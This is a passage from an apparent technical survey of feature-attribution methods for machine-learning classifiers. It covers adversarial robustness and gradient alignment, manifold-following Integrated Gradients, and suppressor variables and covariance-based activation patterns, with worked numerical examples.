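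Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used for this dataset. Lowering the first five numbers gives 0.65 and four values of −0.35, which sum to −0.75, so the predicted class flips. A more robust function ignores any number between −0.35 and 0.35 and counts only the excess beyond that range. Its output after the attack is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, so the class stays the same. At the original input, this function's gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 everywhere else. Robustness removes the leakage here by removing the model's response to small changes in the empty positions, and the explanation changes because the model has changed. Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks also had gradients that highlighted only the signal position.

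For ordinary photographs, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance, so they ranked pixels by gradient size and trained new networks on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. With standard networks on CIFAR10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever the images kept less than 40 per cent of their pixels. With robust networks, the highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy. The test shows which pixels contain information about the class, but the original network may not have used those pixels.

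### Sparse gradients and tangent gradients

Adversarial training can also make gradients look cleaner for a reason unrelated to the manifold. The MNIST32 result comes from training against ℓ₂ attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. Many other researchers use ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel separately. The worst ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so training against these attacks favours gradients with a small sum rather than a small Euclidean length.

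The two kinds of training can produce different gradients. In the thermometer example, where the data lie on x₂ = 2x₁, a linear model without a constant term equals x₁ on the data if its weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The shortest such weight vector is (0.2, 0.4), which is tangent to the line. The one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 0.5), which gives the first thermometer no weight and has a tangential fraction of 0.89. Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours this second vector, which is sparser but has a normal component.

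*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks under a close variant of adversarial training, in which the attacks shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The trained networks approach a best possible classifier that minimises a combination of its complexity and, for ℓ∞ attacks, the average ℓ₁ norm of its gradient. In experiments on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, stronger ℓ∞ training gave sparser gradients, while ℓ₂ training on CIFAR10 did not increase sparsity on a standard measure. Even weak ℓ∞ training made the gradients sparser, with little loss of accuracy.

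A clean appearance is therefore poor evidence that an ℓ∞-trained network's gradient lies in the tangent space. But sparsity cannot easily explain the rise from 0.31 to 0.68 on MNIST32, because Bordt and colleagues used ℓ₂ attacks and directly measured the fraction of the gradient in the tangent space.

### Recent uses and limits of aligned gradients

Other researchers now rely on the alignment of robust classifiers' gradients with the data manifold. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that a robust classifier's gradients were stable enough to steer an image generator, while those of a non-robust one were not. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classification, on the grounds that their gradients follow the manifold.

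Alignment can also harm privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a face-recognition model to reconstruct people's faces. The gradients of more robust models generally had more recognisable facial structure, and in the clearest cases they traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found much weaker alignment using another measure, the overlap between the main directions in which natural images vary and the main directions in which the inputs that a network assigns to a class vary. The overlap was about what chance would give for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. This doesn't contradict the tangential fractions, because the overlap compares large sets of images as a whole, whereas the tangent space differs from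 image to image. But it counts against the stronger idea that a robust network has learned the shape of the image manifold.

### What projection would still remove

For an ordinary network such as the standard MNIST32 classifier, projecting the gradient onto the tangent space deletes its normal component, which hides most of the model's sensitivity to noise. If robust training made the gradient exactly tangent, projection would remove nothing, and both sides of the dispute would recommend the same explanation.

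Current robust networks are some way from that point. At a fraction of 0.68, the normal component still has 73 per cent of the gradient's length, although the ratio of its length to the tangential component's has fallen from about 3.1 to 1.1. On CIFAR10 and the medical images, Bordt and colleagues plotted fractions no higher than about 0.5 for robust gradients, so at least three-quarters of the squared sensitivity remains in directions that they estimated to be normal, and projection would hide it.

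Retraining also cannot explain decisions a model has already made. If a hospital replaces a standard classifier with a robust one, the new gradients describe the new classifier. A doctor reviewing an old diagnosis still needs the gradient of the classifier that made it.

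## Integrated Gradients with paths and baselines chosen to follow the manifold

If a classifier is already in use, researchers can change where the explanation method queries it instead of changing the model. Integrated Gradients allows this because it adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and the person explaining the model chooses the path and the baseline.

### Why the straight path leaves the manifold

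The usual baseline for images is solid black. The straight path from it to a photograph multiplies every pixel of the photograph by the same factor, which rises from 0 to 1. At a factor of 0.02 the picture looks black to a person, but it contains every edge and texture at very low contrast, and photo collections have almost no pictures like it. If the baseline is another photograph, the image halfway along the path shows both photographs overlaid, like a double exposure.

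In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues tracked a classifier's score along such a path to a picture of a dog. The score rose steeply near the start and then barely changed for much of the way. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients collects most of its attribution early, while the path is still far from the input. Gradients at unrealistic images can therefore strongly influence the final map.

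A small example shows the damage this can do. Suppose the data lie on a quarter of the unit circle, with the baseline at (1, 0) and the input at (0, 1). Take two models:

p = x₂ and q = x₂ + 3(1 − x₁² − x₂²)²

The bracket is zero on the circle, so p and q have the same outputs there. They also have the same gradients there, because the bracket is squared. The straight path runs inside the circle, through points (1 − t, t) where the bracket equals 2t(1 − t). On this path, the extra term adds 24∫₀¹ t(1 − t)² dt = 2 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 2 from the score of x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1) for p but (2, −1) for q. With a path along the circle, it gives (0, 1) for both models.

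### Shortest paths on a learned surface

Zaher and colleagues replaced the straight line with a path of this second kind. They trained a variational autoencoder on photographs of pets or flowers, with 9,216 code entries for images of 110,592 pixel values. To explain an image, they encoded it and the baseline and placed a series of codes z₀, …, z_T at equal intervals on the straight line between the two codes. They then adjusted all but the two end codes by gradient descent to reduce

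E = (T/2) Σᵢ ‖D(zᵢ₊₁) − D(zᵢ)‖²

where D is the decoder. This quantity is small when the decoded images form a short path with even steps, so the procedure approximates a geodesic, the shortest route within the decoder's surface. It stops after at most 300 rounds. At each decoded image, the method multiplies the classifier's pixel gradient by the change in pixels to the next image, and adds up the results.

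"Shortest" here refers to change in pixels. Geodesic Integrated Gradients, as described in *FRInGe* (2026), measures length with the model's derivatives instead, so its paths depend on the classifier and don't necessarily stay near real images.

Small changes to the pet photographs altered the manifold maps much less than the ordinary Integrated Gradients maps. The largest change Zaher and colleagues found was 0.17 on their scale for the manifold maps and 0.87 for the ordinary ones. They also altered images so that ordinary Integrated Gradients produced the map of an unrelated picture. The structural similarity between the maps before and after this attack was 0.36 to 0.48 for the ordinary maps, depending on the network, and 0.86 to 0.91 for the manifold maps.

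Some of this stability probably comes from the autoencoder. The path ends at the reconstruction of the image, and Zaher and colleagues point out that encoding and decoding tend to remove small perturbations. The map may therefore explain a cleaned-up copy of the attacked image. They also designed the attack against the straight path, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would resist an attacker who knew about the new path.

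The experiments also made the manifold easier to follow than it would be in practice. Like Bordt and colleagues, Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on reconstructions, so the decoded images on the path looked like the training data. Because the autoencoder could not reproduce plain black or white images, they added such images to its training set. This put the baseline on the learned manifold, but the decoder still has no intermediate photographs from which to learn a realistic transition between a black image and a dog.

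### A realistic path with scores of 11 and −10

Even a path that never leaves the true manifold doesn't make the attribution tangent. Take

F = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)

which is the thermometer model 11x₁ − 10x₂ written differently. On the data x₂ = x₁, so F equals x₁. Let both readings rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Every point on this path is a realistic pair, and F rises by 1. The scores are nevertheless 11 for the first thermometer and −10 for the second, because the gradient is (11, −10) throughout and each reading rises by 1. The model x₁ gets scores of 1 and 0 on the same path, although no recorded pair of readings could tell it apart from F.

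For a general path γ(t), the score of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

and the scores add up to ∫₀¹ ∇F(γ(t))·γ′(t) dt. If the path stays on the manifold, its velocity γ′ is a tangent vector, and the normal component of the gradient contributes nothing to this dot product. The total therefore depends only on the tangential gradient. But a single score uses only one term of the dot product. The normal component of F's gradient, (10.5, −10.5), adds 10.5 to one score and subtracts 10.5 from the other, and the two contributions cancel only in the sum.

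Taking a different path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would not change the scores. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so each feature's score is its weight times its total change. A realistic path prevents the model's behavior at unrealistic points from affecting the explanation, as on the circle, but the normal component of the gradient at realistic points can still affect it.

Projecting the gradient at each point of the path onto the tangent space at that point would remove that component. For F this gives (0.5, 0.5), and the total is still 1. Any two models with the same outputs on the manifold would then get the same scores, even if the manifold is curved. Anders and colleagues' projection along a straight path does not guarantee this on a curved manifold. However, the scores may still not form a tangent vector, and they would not show how F responds to a faulty thermometer.

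### Guided paths through an autoencoder's codes

Guided Integrated Gradients, an earlier method, chooses its path to avoid large gradients by changing only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step. For F it would raise the second thermometer first, since 10 is less than 11, and so pass through the unrealistic pair (0, 1). With photographs, the path also passes through unrealistic images, because changing a few pixels at a time ignores the way neighbouring pixels vary together.

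Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, applied the same rule to the codes of an autoencoder. They start at the baseline's code and take 200 steps. At each step they decode the current code into an image, compute how fast the class probability changes with each code entry, and move the 5 per cent of entries with the smallest rates toward the code of the image being explained. One code entry usually affects many pixels, so pixels in the decoded images change together. The scores are again sums of pixel gradients times pixel changes.

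Since decoders are imperfect, Kim and colleagues replace the first and last decoded images with the real baseline and the real input. The scores then approximately add up to the difference between the model's outputs for those two images, but the first and last steps leave the decoder's surface. Any detail of the input that the autoencoder loses enters the path only in the last step.

The normal component of the gradient still affects the scores, because the final sum uses the full pixel gradient. It doesn't affect the derivatives of f with respect to the code entries, which are Jᵀ∇f, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. With the decoder D(z) = (z, z), the models F and x₁ both have a derivative of 1 with respect to z and follow the same path, but F's scores are still 11 and −10.

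Kim and colleagues compared the methods with a measure called DiffID, which tracks the class probability as pixels are kept or removed in order of their scores. Higher values are better. These are the results for one of their three networks, ResNet18:

| Method | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.379 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Enhanced IG (straight line between codes) | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
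| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.349 | 0.167 | 0.152 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.254 |
| Manifold-aligned guided version | 0.464 | 0.239 | 0.271 |

Across the three networks and three datasets, the manifold-aligned guided version scored highest in eight of nine comparisons and beat ordinary guidance in all nine. Enhanced IG, which also evaluates the network on decoded images but does not avoid large gradients, scored below plain Integrated Gradients in all nine. This suggests that realistic images alone are not enough to improve the scores, and that the gain comes from combining the decoder with guidance.

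The low scores for Manifold Integrated Gradients are weaker evidence against it. Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300 rounds of path adjustment, but Kim and colleagues ran only two, so their paths probably stayed close to the straight line between codes. Their classifiers had also been trained on original photographs and might use detail that the decoded images lacked.

The choice of autoencoder mattered too. Of the four that Kim and colleagues tried on ImageNet, the one with the lowest reconstruction error gave the worst DiffID, 0.233 compared with 0.264 for the best. They suggest that accurate reconstruction is not enough and that an autoencoder also has to suit the kind of images being explained.

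They also measured that images along the path looked less different from the input than with ordinary guidance. This is only indirect evidence that the path follows the manifold. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) cautions that intermediate images can look more structured than a pixel blend without lying on the data manifold, and that strictly claiming the path stays on the manifold would require a proof for every point.

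Several of the same researchers have since built a path without an autoencoder. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply a singular value decomposition to the pixel difference between baseline and image and introduce the largest components first. They prove that this order reconstructs the difference as accurately as possible at each level of complexity, but note that this does not show whether the scores are faithful. Similarly, a geodesic's optimal length does not show whether its scores are faithful.

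### Paths through observed genotypes

Some inputs have no smooth manifold to follow. A genotype records whether a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the alternative form of each genetic variant. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, explain a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 such variants. The network looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each of the three values. It has no embedding for 0.5 copies, so the straight path between two genotypes passes through inputs the network cannot process.

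One can instead draw a straight line between the embeddings, but halfway along it the network receives a blend of two people's genotypes that nobody has. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore route the path through real people:

1. They link each person in the training data to the five others whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants.
2. They add the patient to this network of links and find the shortest route from a healthy person, who serves as the baseline.
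3. They join the embeddings of consecutive people on the route with straight segments, and add up the gradient times the change in embedding along each segment.
4. They repeat this with other healthy people as baselines and average the scores.

A graph may contain several equally short routes, as *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also notes, so ties are broken at random. The word "manifold" is avoided because genotypes form a finite set of separate points, so there is no tangent space to project onto.

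The choice of path changed the explanation considerably. The network's gradients were on average 2.5 times as large along the straight line as along the new paths, and the two rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41. When Niwarthana and colleagues reset the top-ranked variants one by one, the network's confidence fell faster with the new ranking (an area under the curve of 0.39, compared with 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, where lower is better). A Shapley-value method that filled in missing variants from real genotypes also scored 0.39, so the result does not show that an explanation needs a path.

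Simulated data gave a clearer test, because the researchers chose which 30 variants caused the disease. They scored each method on how well it found these variants. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02.

| Simulated people and effects | Integrated Gradients | Path through observed genotypes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, variants add up | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 2,000, variants interact | 0.31 | 0.57 |
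| 200, variants interact | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The near-tie in the first row is what we would expect if the network had learned a nearly additive rule, since the path doesn't affect a linear model's attributions. The gain appears when variants interact and the gradient changes along the path. The last row is closest to the real study, which had 217 people, so Niwarthana and colleagues treat their rankings of individual variants as weak evidence.

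The real study also had few people for a method that routes through them, with only about 150 in the training set. A patient and a baseline differed at 612 variants on average. To prevent variants on which the two agree from gaining a score, Niwarthana and colleagues allow a route to pass only through people who match both at all of those variants, typically more than 1,000. If no such route exists, the method uses the direct line between embeddings and loses its advantage. Even a successful route leaves the data between one person and the next.

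Observed waypoints also don't determine how to divide the credit between features. Suppose people always inherit two variants together. Every real genotype then has equal values for both, so any path through real genotypes changes them together, but a network could still respond to their difference. If it computes 11x₁ − 10x₂, the variants get scores of 11 and −10 for each copy gained. Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that two networks computing the same function with different embeddings can get different scores.

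### Baselines chosen for alignment

Simpson and colleagues keep the straight path and change the baseline instead. For each image x, they estimate the tangent space from a decoder's Jacobian and look for a baseline α that minimises

½‖A(α) − PA(α)‖²

where A(α) is the Integrated Gradients attribution with that baseline. This is half the squared length of the normal component, and they reduce it by gradient descent on α. In their published examples, one image each from MNIST32, FashionMNIST and FER2013 (a set of facial expressions), the squared tangential fraction was between 0.92 and 0.95. Four standard baselines gave between 0.05 and 0.24 for the same images.

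Optimising the baseline changes what Integrated Gradients explains. The method divides f(x) − f(α) among the input features, so it explains why the output for x differs from the output for the baseline α. A black baseline is the same for all images, whereas an optimised baseline varies with the image and the network. The researcher has also selected the optimised baseline for how the resulting attributions look.

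Choosing a baseline to make the attribution align with the manifold can hide the feature that matters most. Loan classifier A scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. For a woman whose income is 0.5, using a man with the same income as the baseline gives the attribution (−1.8, 0, 0), all of it for gender. Using a woman whose income is 0.3 gives (0, 0.02, 0). Both attributions are correct, but if the bank has estimated the tangent direction from applicants of the same gender, (0, 1, 0.4), the first has a tangential fraction of 0 and the second a fraction of 0.93. Selecting the baseline for alignment would therefore favor the second woman and leave gender out of the explanation of a refusal that depended on it.

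Alignment can also come almost entirely from the baseline, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by x − α. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, none of them zero, the baseline

αᵢ = xᵢ − τᵢ/wᵢ

gives exactly the attribution τ, for any tangent vector τ one likes. Take F at the input (1, 1). The baseline (10/11, 1.1) gives scores of 11 × 1/11 = 1 and −10 × (−0.1) = 1. The attribution (1, 1) is perfectly tangent and looks the same as one for a model that averages the thermometers. The weights of 11 and −10 have disappeared into the baseline, which is itself an unrealistic pair of readings.

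This trick fails if the baseline has to be realistic. From the baseline (a, a), the scores are (1 − a) × (11, −10), with a tangential fraction of 0.05 for every a. The normal component has length about 15(1 − a), so gradient descent would move the baseline toward the input, shrinking the attribution without changing its direction. Simpson and colleagues exclude only α = x, so this example has no best baseline, because a closer one always gives a smaller normal component. The tangential fraction does not depend on length, so the high fractions in their examples show that the search did more than shrink the attributions.

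How it did so is less clear. Their theory places the baseline on the manifold, but the procedure they describe has no step to keep it there. On MNIST32, a tangent attribution must satisfy 1,014 conditions, one for each normal direction. A baseline on the manifold has only ten adjustable numbers, while an unrestricted one has 1,024. Squared fractions above 0.9 are therefore easier to explain if the baselines left the manifold. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how much of the alignment depends on what the network has learned.

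### The random level on CIFAR10

Simpson and colleagues consider an attribution sufficiently aligned if it scores higher than a random vector would. But they compare squared fractions with the random level for unsquared fractions, which sets their threshold for CIFAR10 at 0.22 instead of 0.047.

Simpson and colleagues report that all the standard baselines fall significantly below the line on CIFAR10, which would mean that Integrated Gradients avoids the tangent space more than chance would. But the line is too high to support that conclusion. The average CIFAR10 fractions from Bordt and colleagues' user study, 0.27 for the gradient and 0.43 for Input × Gradient, become 0.07 and 0.18 when squared. Both would fall below the line, although the second is about four times the actual random level. Simpson and colleagues leave for later work whether the choice of 144 dimensions affects the CIFAR10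 results, but the misplaced line may account for much of the apparent failure.

The same error affects MNIST32, where the line for random attributions belongs at 0.01, not 0.10. In the published example, using the most distant image as the baseline gave 0.107, about eleven times the random level. Simpson and colleagues describe the map as random noise, and the value does look like chance on their scale.

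Moving the line doesn't change the order of the methods, and the optimised baseline is still far ahead. The correction assumes that the plots show squared fractions, as their caption states. If they show unsquared fractions, the line is in the right place and the standard baselines did score below chance on CIFAR10.

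## A duplicated input and a suppressor variable in linear models

Projection also changes how an attribution divides credit among inputs that carry overlapping information. This is clearest in linear models, because their gradient is constant and the tangent space of simple data has an exact formula.

### Income and taxes in different units

Take the bank's rule again, taxes = 0.4 × income, and let a model's score equal income, so that it ignores taxes. Its gradient is (1, 0), and the data run in the direction (1, 0.4). Projection gives

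P∇f = (1, 0.4)/1.16 = (0.862, 0.345)

For an applicant with inputs (1, 0.4), multiplying each entry by its input gives credits of 0.862 and 0.138. These add up to the score of 1, so the credit for taxes is about 14 per cent of the score.

Now suppose that income is in units of 100,000 euros and the bank changes only the unit in which it records taxes.

| Unit for taxes | Applicant's inputs | Projected gradient | Credit for taxes |
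|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 euros | (1, 0.4) | (0.862, 0.345) | 14% |
| 40,000 euros | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |
| 1,000 euros | (1, 40) | (0.0006, 0.025) | 99.9% |

If taxes are s times income, projection gives them s²/(1 + s²) of the credit. Without projection, Input × Gradient gives taxes no credit in any row, because changing an input's unit multiplies the input and divides its gradient entry by the same factor.

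The unit enters at the last step of the projection. Restricting the derivative to the manifold only means working out how fast the score changes as an applicant moves along the data line. The answer is 1 per unit of income, and finding it requires no notion of angle. But an explanation needs two numbers, a for income and b for taxes, and the restricted derivative fixes only their combination:

a + 0.4b = 1

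The pairs (1, 0), (0, 2.5) and (0.862, 0.345) all satisfy this. Orthogonal projection gives the pair with the smallest a² + b², which treats a rate per unit of income and a rate per unit of tax as comparable. Stretching the tax axis changes which lines meet at right angles, and therefore the pair that projection gives.

The tangential fraction depends on units for the same reason. For the same model and applicants, it is 0.93 in the first row, 0.71 in the second and 0.025 in the third. Pixels share a unit, so ordinary right angles are a natural choice for images, but incomes, ages and test results have no common unit. Anders and colleagues scaled their loan inputs to similar sizes, which is sensible but still a convention. Another convention is to give every column unit variance, so that exact duplicates share credit equally, but the shares still depend on the number of copies. If the bank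 stores income in nine more columns that the model doesn't use, the column it does use keeps a tenth of the credit.

As with the loan classifiers, the projected gradient correctly predicts the effect of a realistic change, such as a pay rise that also raises taxes, in every row's units. The combined attribution for income and taxes is also the same in every row, so a bank that projects its explanations would do better to report one score for the pair.

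### A protected attribute with an exact proxy

The split matters more if the bank must not use one of the columns. Suppose that column is age, and the table also contains dates of birth. On any given day, age and date of birth in years add up to the same number for everyone, so the data lie along a line in the direction (1, −1).

A model that scores applicants by −0.02 × age has the gradient (−0.02, 0), which projects to (−0.01, 0.01). Projection halves the entry for age and gives the other half to date of birth, with the opposite sign. A model that uses only date of birth, with a weight of 0.02, has the gradient (0, 0.02), which also projects to (−0.01, 0.01). The projected gradient shows this model's link to age, which the full gradient does not show.

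Whether this helps an auditor depends on the purpose of the audit. Under both models, an applicant who is ten years older scores 0.2 less, as the projected gradient predicts. If the law forbids that effect, the auditor doesn't need to know which column produces it. But an auditor who has to establish whether the model uses the age column needs the full gradient. The models' scores also diverge over time. A year later, the second model gives a 40-year-old 0.02 more than it gave a 40-year-old before, while the first gives the same score.

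A dishonest bank can also hide its use of age through its choice of units. If it records dates of birth in days, the data direction becomes (1, −365), and age gets less than 0.001% of the projected credit under either model. Reporting the combined credit for age and date of birth prevents this, but the auditor has to know that the two columns carry the same information.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) similarly suggests using Shapley values, another attribution method, to detect a model's hidden dependence on an excluded attribute. It adds that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies for that attribute.

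### A suppressor variable

Most proxies are inexact, so the data fill the whole plane and there is no normal direction to remove. Correlated inputs can still make a linear model's weights hard to interpret. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest s and a disturbance n, such as the heartbeat. The second contains only the disturbance:

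x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size even though x₂ contains no signal. An input like x₂, which improves a prediction without being informative about the target by itself, is called a suppressor variable.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of their examples, the first channel's correlation with the class was 0.83 and the second's was 0.04, about chance level. The best linear classifier raised the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

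Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the model's output is present in each input. For a model with output ŝ = w·x, they look for a vector a such that

x = aŝ + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. (All variables have mean zero.) Multiplying by ŝ and averaging removes ε and leaves

a = Cov(x, ŝ)/Var(ŝ) = Σw/Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If s and n are independent with variance 1, then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is

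Σw = (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0)

and the suppressor's score is zero. The same weights give a different pattern with other data. If revenue and costs vary independently with variance 1, profit has the weights (1, −1) and the pattern is also (1, −1).

### The covariance transform as a graded projection

Multiplying by Σ is closely related to tangent projection. Let q₁, …, q_d be perpendicular unit vectors along the principal directions of the data, and let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances in those directions. Then

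Σw = λ₁(q₁·w)q₁ + … + λ_d(q_d·w)q_d

Tangent projection is the same sum with every λ replaced by 1 in tangent directions and 0 in normal ones. The covariance transform instead multiplies each component by the variance of the data in its direction. The two results are proportional if the data have equal variance in all tangent directions and none in normal ones, which is always the case when the data lie on a line. For the model that uses only income, Σw and the projected gradient are both multiples of (1, 0.4).

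The two can differ sharply when the variances are unequal. The suppressor data have one wide and one narrow direction:

| | Variance | Component of w | After covariance transform | After projection onto wide direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide direction (0.85, 0.53) | 2.62 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Narrow direction (0.53, −0.85) | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.17) |

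If a researcher treats the narrow direction as off-manifold, projection gives the suppressor a positive score, although its weight is negative. The covariance transform gives the suppressor a score of zero because the contributions from the two directions cancel exactly. If the disturbance were ten times as strong as the signal, the data would lie close to the line x₁ = x₂. Projecting the weight vector onto the wide direction would then keep only 0.25 per cent of its length, even though the model would still recover the signal perfectly. The covariance transform would still give the pattern (1, 0).

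The covariance transform also handles inexact proxies. Suppose a model uses only a proxy whose correlation with a protected attribute is 0.6, and both columns have unit variance. The pattern assigns 0.6 to the attribute and 1 to the proxy. Exact projection would leave the gradient unchanged, so the attribute would receive zero.

Units also matter less here. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between an input and the output, and dividing it by their standard deviations gives a correlation, which has no units. For the model that reads only income, the correlation is 1 for both income and taxes, whatever the currency. The scores do not have to add up to the output, so there is no arbitrary split.

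However, a pattern does not predict how the output will change. If the disturbance rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same, as the weights (1, −1) predict. Reading the pattern (1, 0) as a gradient would wrongly predict that the output rises by 1. Exact tangent projection still predicts the output change correctly for every realistic change in the inputs, whereas the covariance transform generally does not.

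### Should the suppressor get credit?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, count any credit to x₂ as an error. They use a definition from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They derive the scores that common methods give in a two-input problem much like the one above. The gradient fails their criterion, as does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near one input. The activation pattern passes. A plot of the model's average output for each value of x₂ also passes, because it is flat.

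They worry that people take "important" to mean "associated with the target". Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights in this way to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. They contrast this with a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient, where accurate decoding matters more than where the signal comes from.

An engineer maintaining that interface needs to know about x₂, because if the second electrode falls off and reads zero, the output changes from s to s + n. Replacing its readings with readings from other moments doubles the error variance from 1 to 2, because the old disturbance remains and a new one is added. Retraining without the electrode would reduce the error variance only to 0.5, since the best linear estimate of s from x₁ alone is x₁/2. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025)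 uses this kind of loss of accuracy as its criterion, and calls a feature important only if it provides unique predictive information. By that standard the suppressor is important, while income and taxes are both unimportant, because either can replace the other.

The argument from underdetermination does not justify removing the suppressor's weight. The thermometer models differed only along a direction in which the data never varied. Here the data vary in every direction, so any linear model with the same outputs on the data has the weights (1, −1). Among recordings with the same x₁, those with a lower x₂ have a stronger signal. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) distinguishes a feature's role in the true regression function from its role in one fitted model, and x₂ has a role in both.

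Blood tests show why both sides have a point. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients whose blood glucose depends on diabetes and on the carbohydrates they ate at breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. With their figure of 15 per cent for how common diabetes is, a patient with a glucose level of 125 has about a 96 per cent chance of diabetes after eating 20 grams of carbohydrates, but almost none after eating 100. A doctor explaining the second result should mention breakfast. But an attribution that gives carbohydrates a negative score could lead a patient to believe that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

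Suppressors also complicate audits for discrimination. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute in order to remove its influence. For example, suppose the small print in a test costs candidates 0.1 points per year of age, and ability is unrelated to age. The model

test score + 0.1 × age

recovers ability, and its output is unrelated to age. An auditor who saw the weight on age and had it removed would create a bias against older candidates. The activation pattern correctly gives age a score of zero, but it also hides the weight that keeps the model fair. If the employer later enlarges the print, that weight will start to favour older candidates, and an engineer could foresee this only from the full gradient.

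*Explainable AI needs formalization* concludes that no single explanation can serve a regulator looking for unfair influence, a doctor looking for confounded features and a developer looking for inputs to prune. *Feature salience* (2026) warns against "correcting" an image classifier that uses a watermark only to suppress unwanted variation, since this could needlessly lower its performance. That advice is sound only if people can see that the classifier uses the watermark, and a method that always scores suppressors at zero would not show this.

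### Extensions to non-linear models

In a non-linear model the gradient changes from input to input, so a single set of weights can't describe the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal, which applies the covariance transform near one input at a time. It fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input, then computes how each feature covaries with that linear model's output across the training data, giving nearby examples more weight.

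They illustrate it with two independent signals and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1 it is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets the same attribution as x₁. If d has variance 1, multiplying this gradient by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset gives (1, 2, 0).

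Gjølbye and colleagues derive this zero for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input. But their derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving nearby examples more weight changes those covariances. In the two-channel example, suppose s and n follow normal distributions and the weights fall off with distance as a normal curve with standard deviation h. The suppressor's score, as a multiple of the score for x₁, is then

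−1/(1 + h²)

For h = 10 this is −0.01, so the correction works. For h = 1 it is −0.5, and for a very small h it approaches −1, the plain gradient. So h determines how much credit the suppressor keeps. A wide neighbourhood removes nearly all of that credit but averages over regions where a non-linear model may behave differently.

In tests on synthetic images, the method mostly outperformed ten alternatives at highlighting the shapes that determined the class. When the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, simple edge detectors did about as well or better. These tests can't settle whether suppressors deserve credit, because the scoring counts all credit outside the shapes as error, even if the network uses the background to cancel noise. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on validation images with known answers, which someone explaining a real network would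 not have.

Martin and Haufe note that scoring features one at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if two independent inputs are each equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the target is their product, neither input is correlated with the target, but together they determine it. The covariance transform would give both inputs a score of zero for a model that computes the product perfectly.

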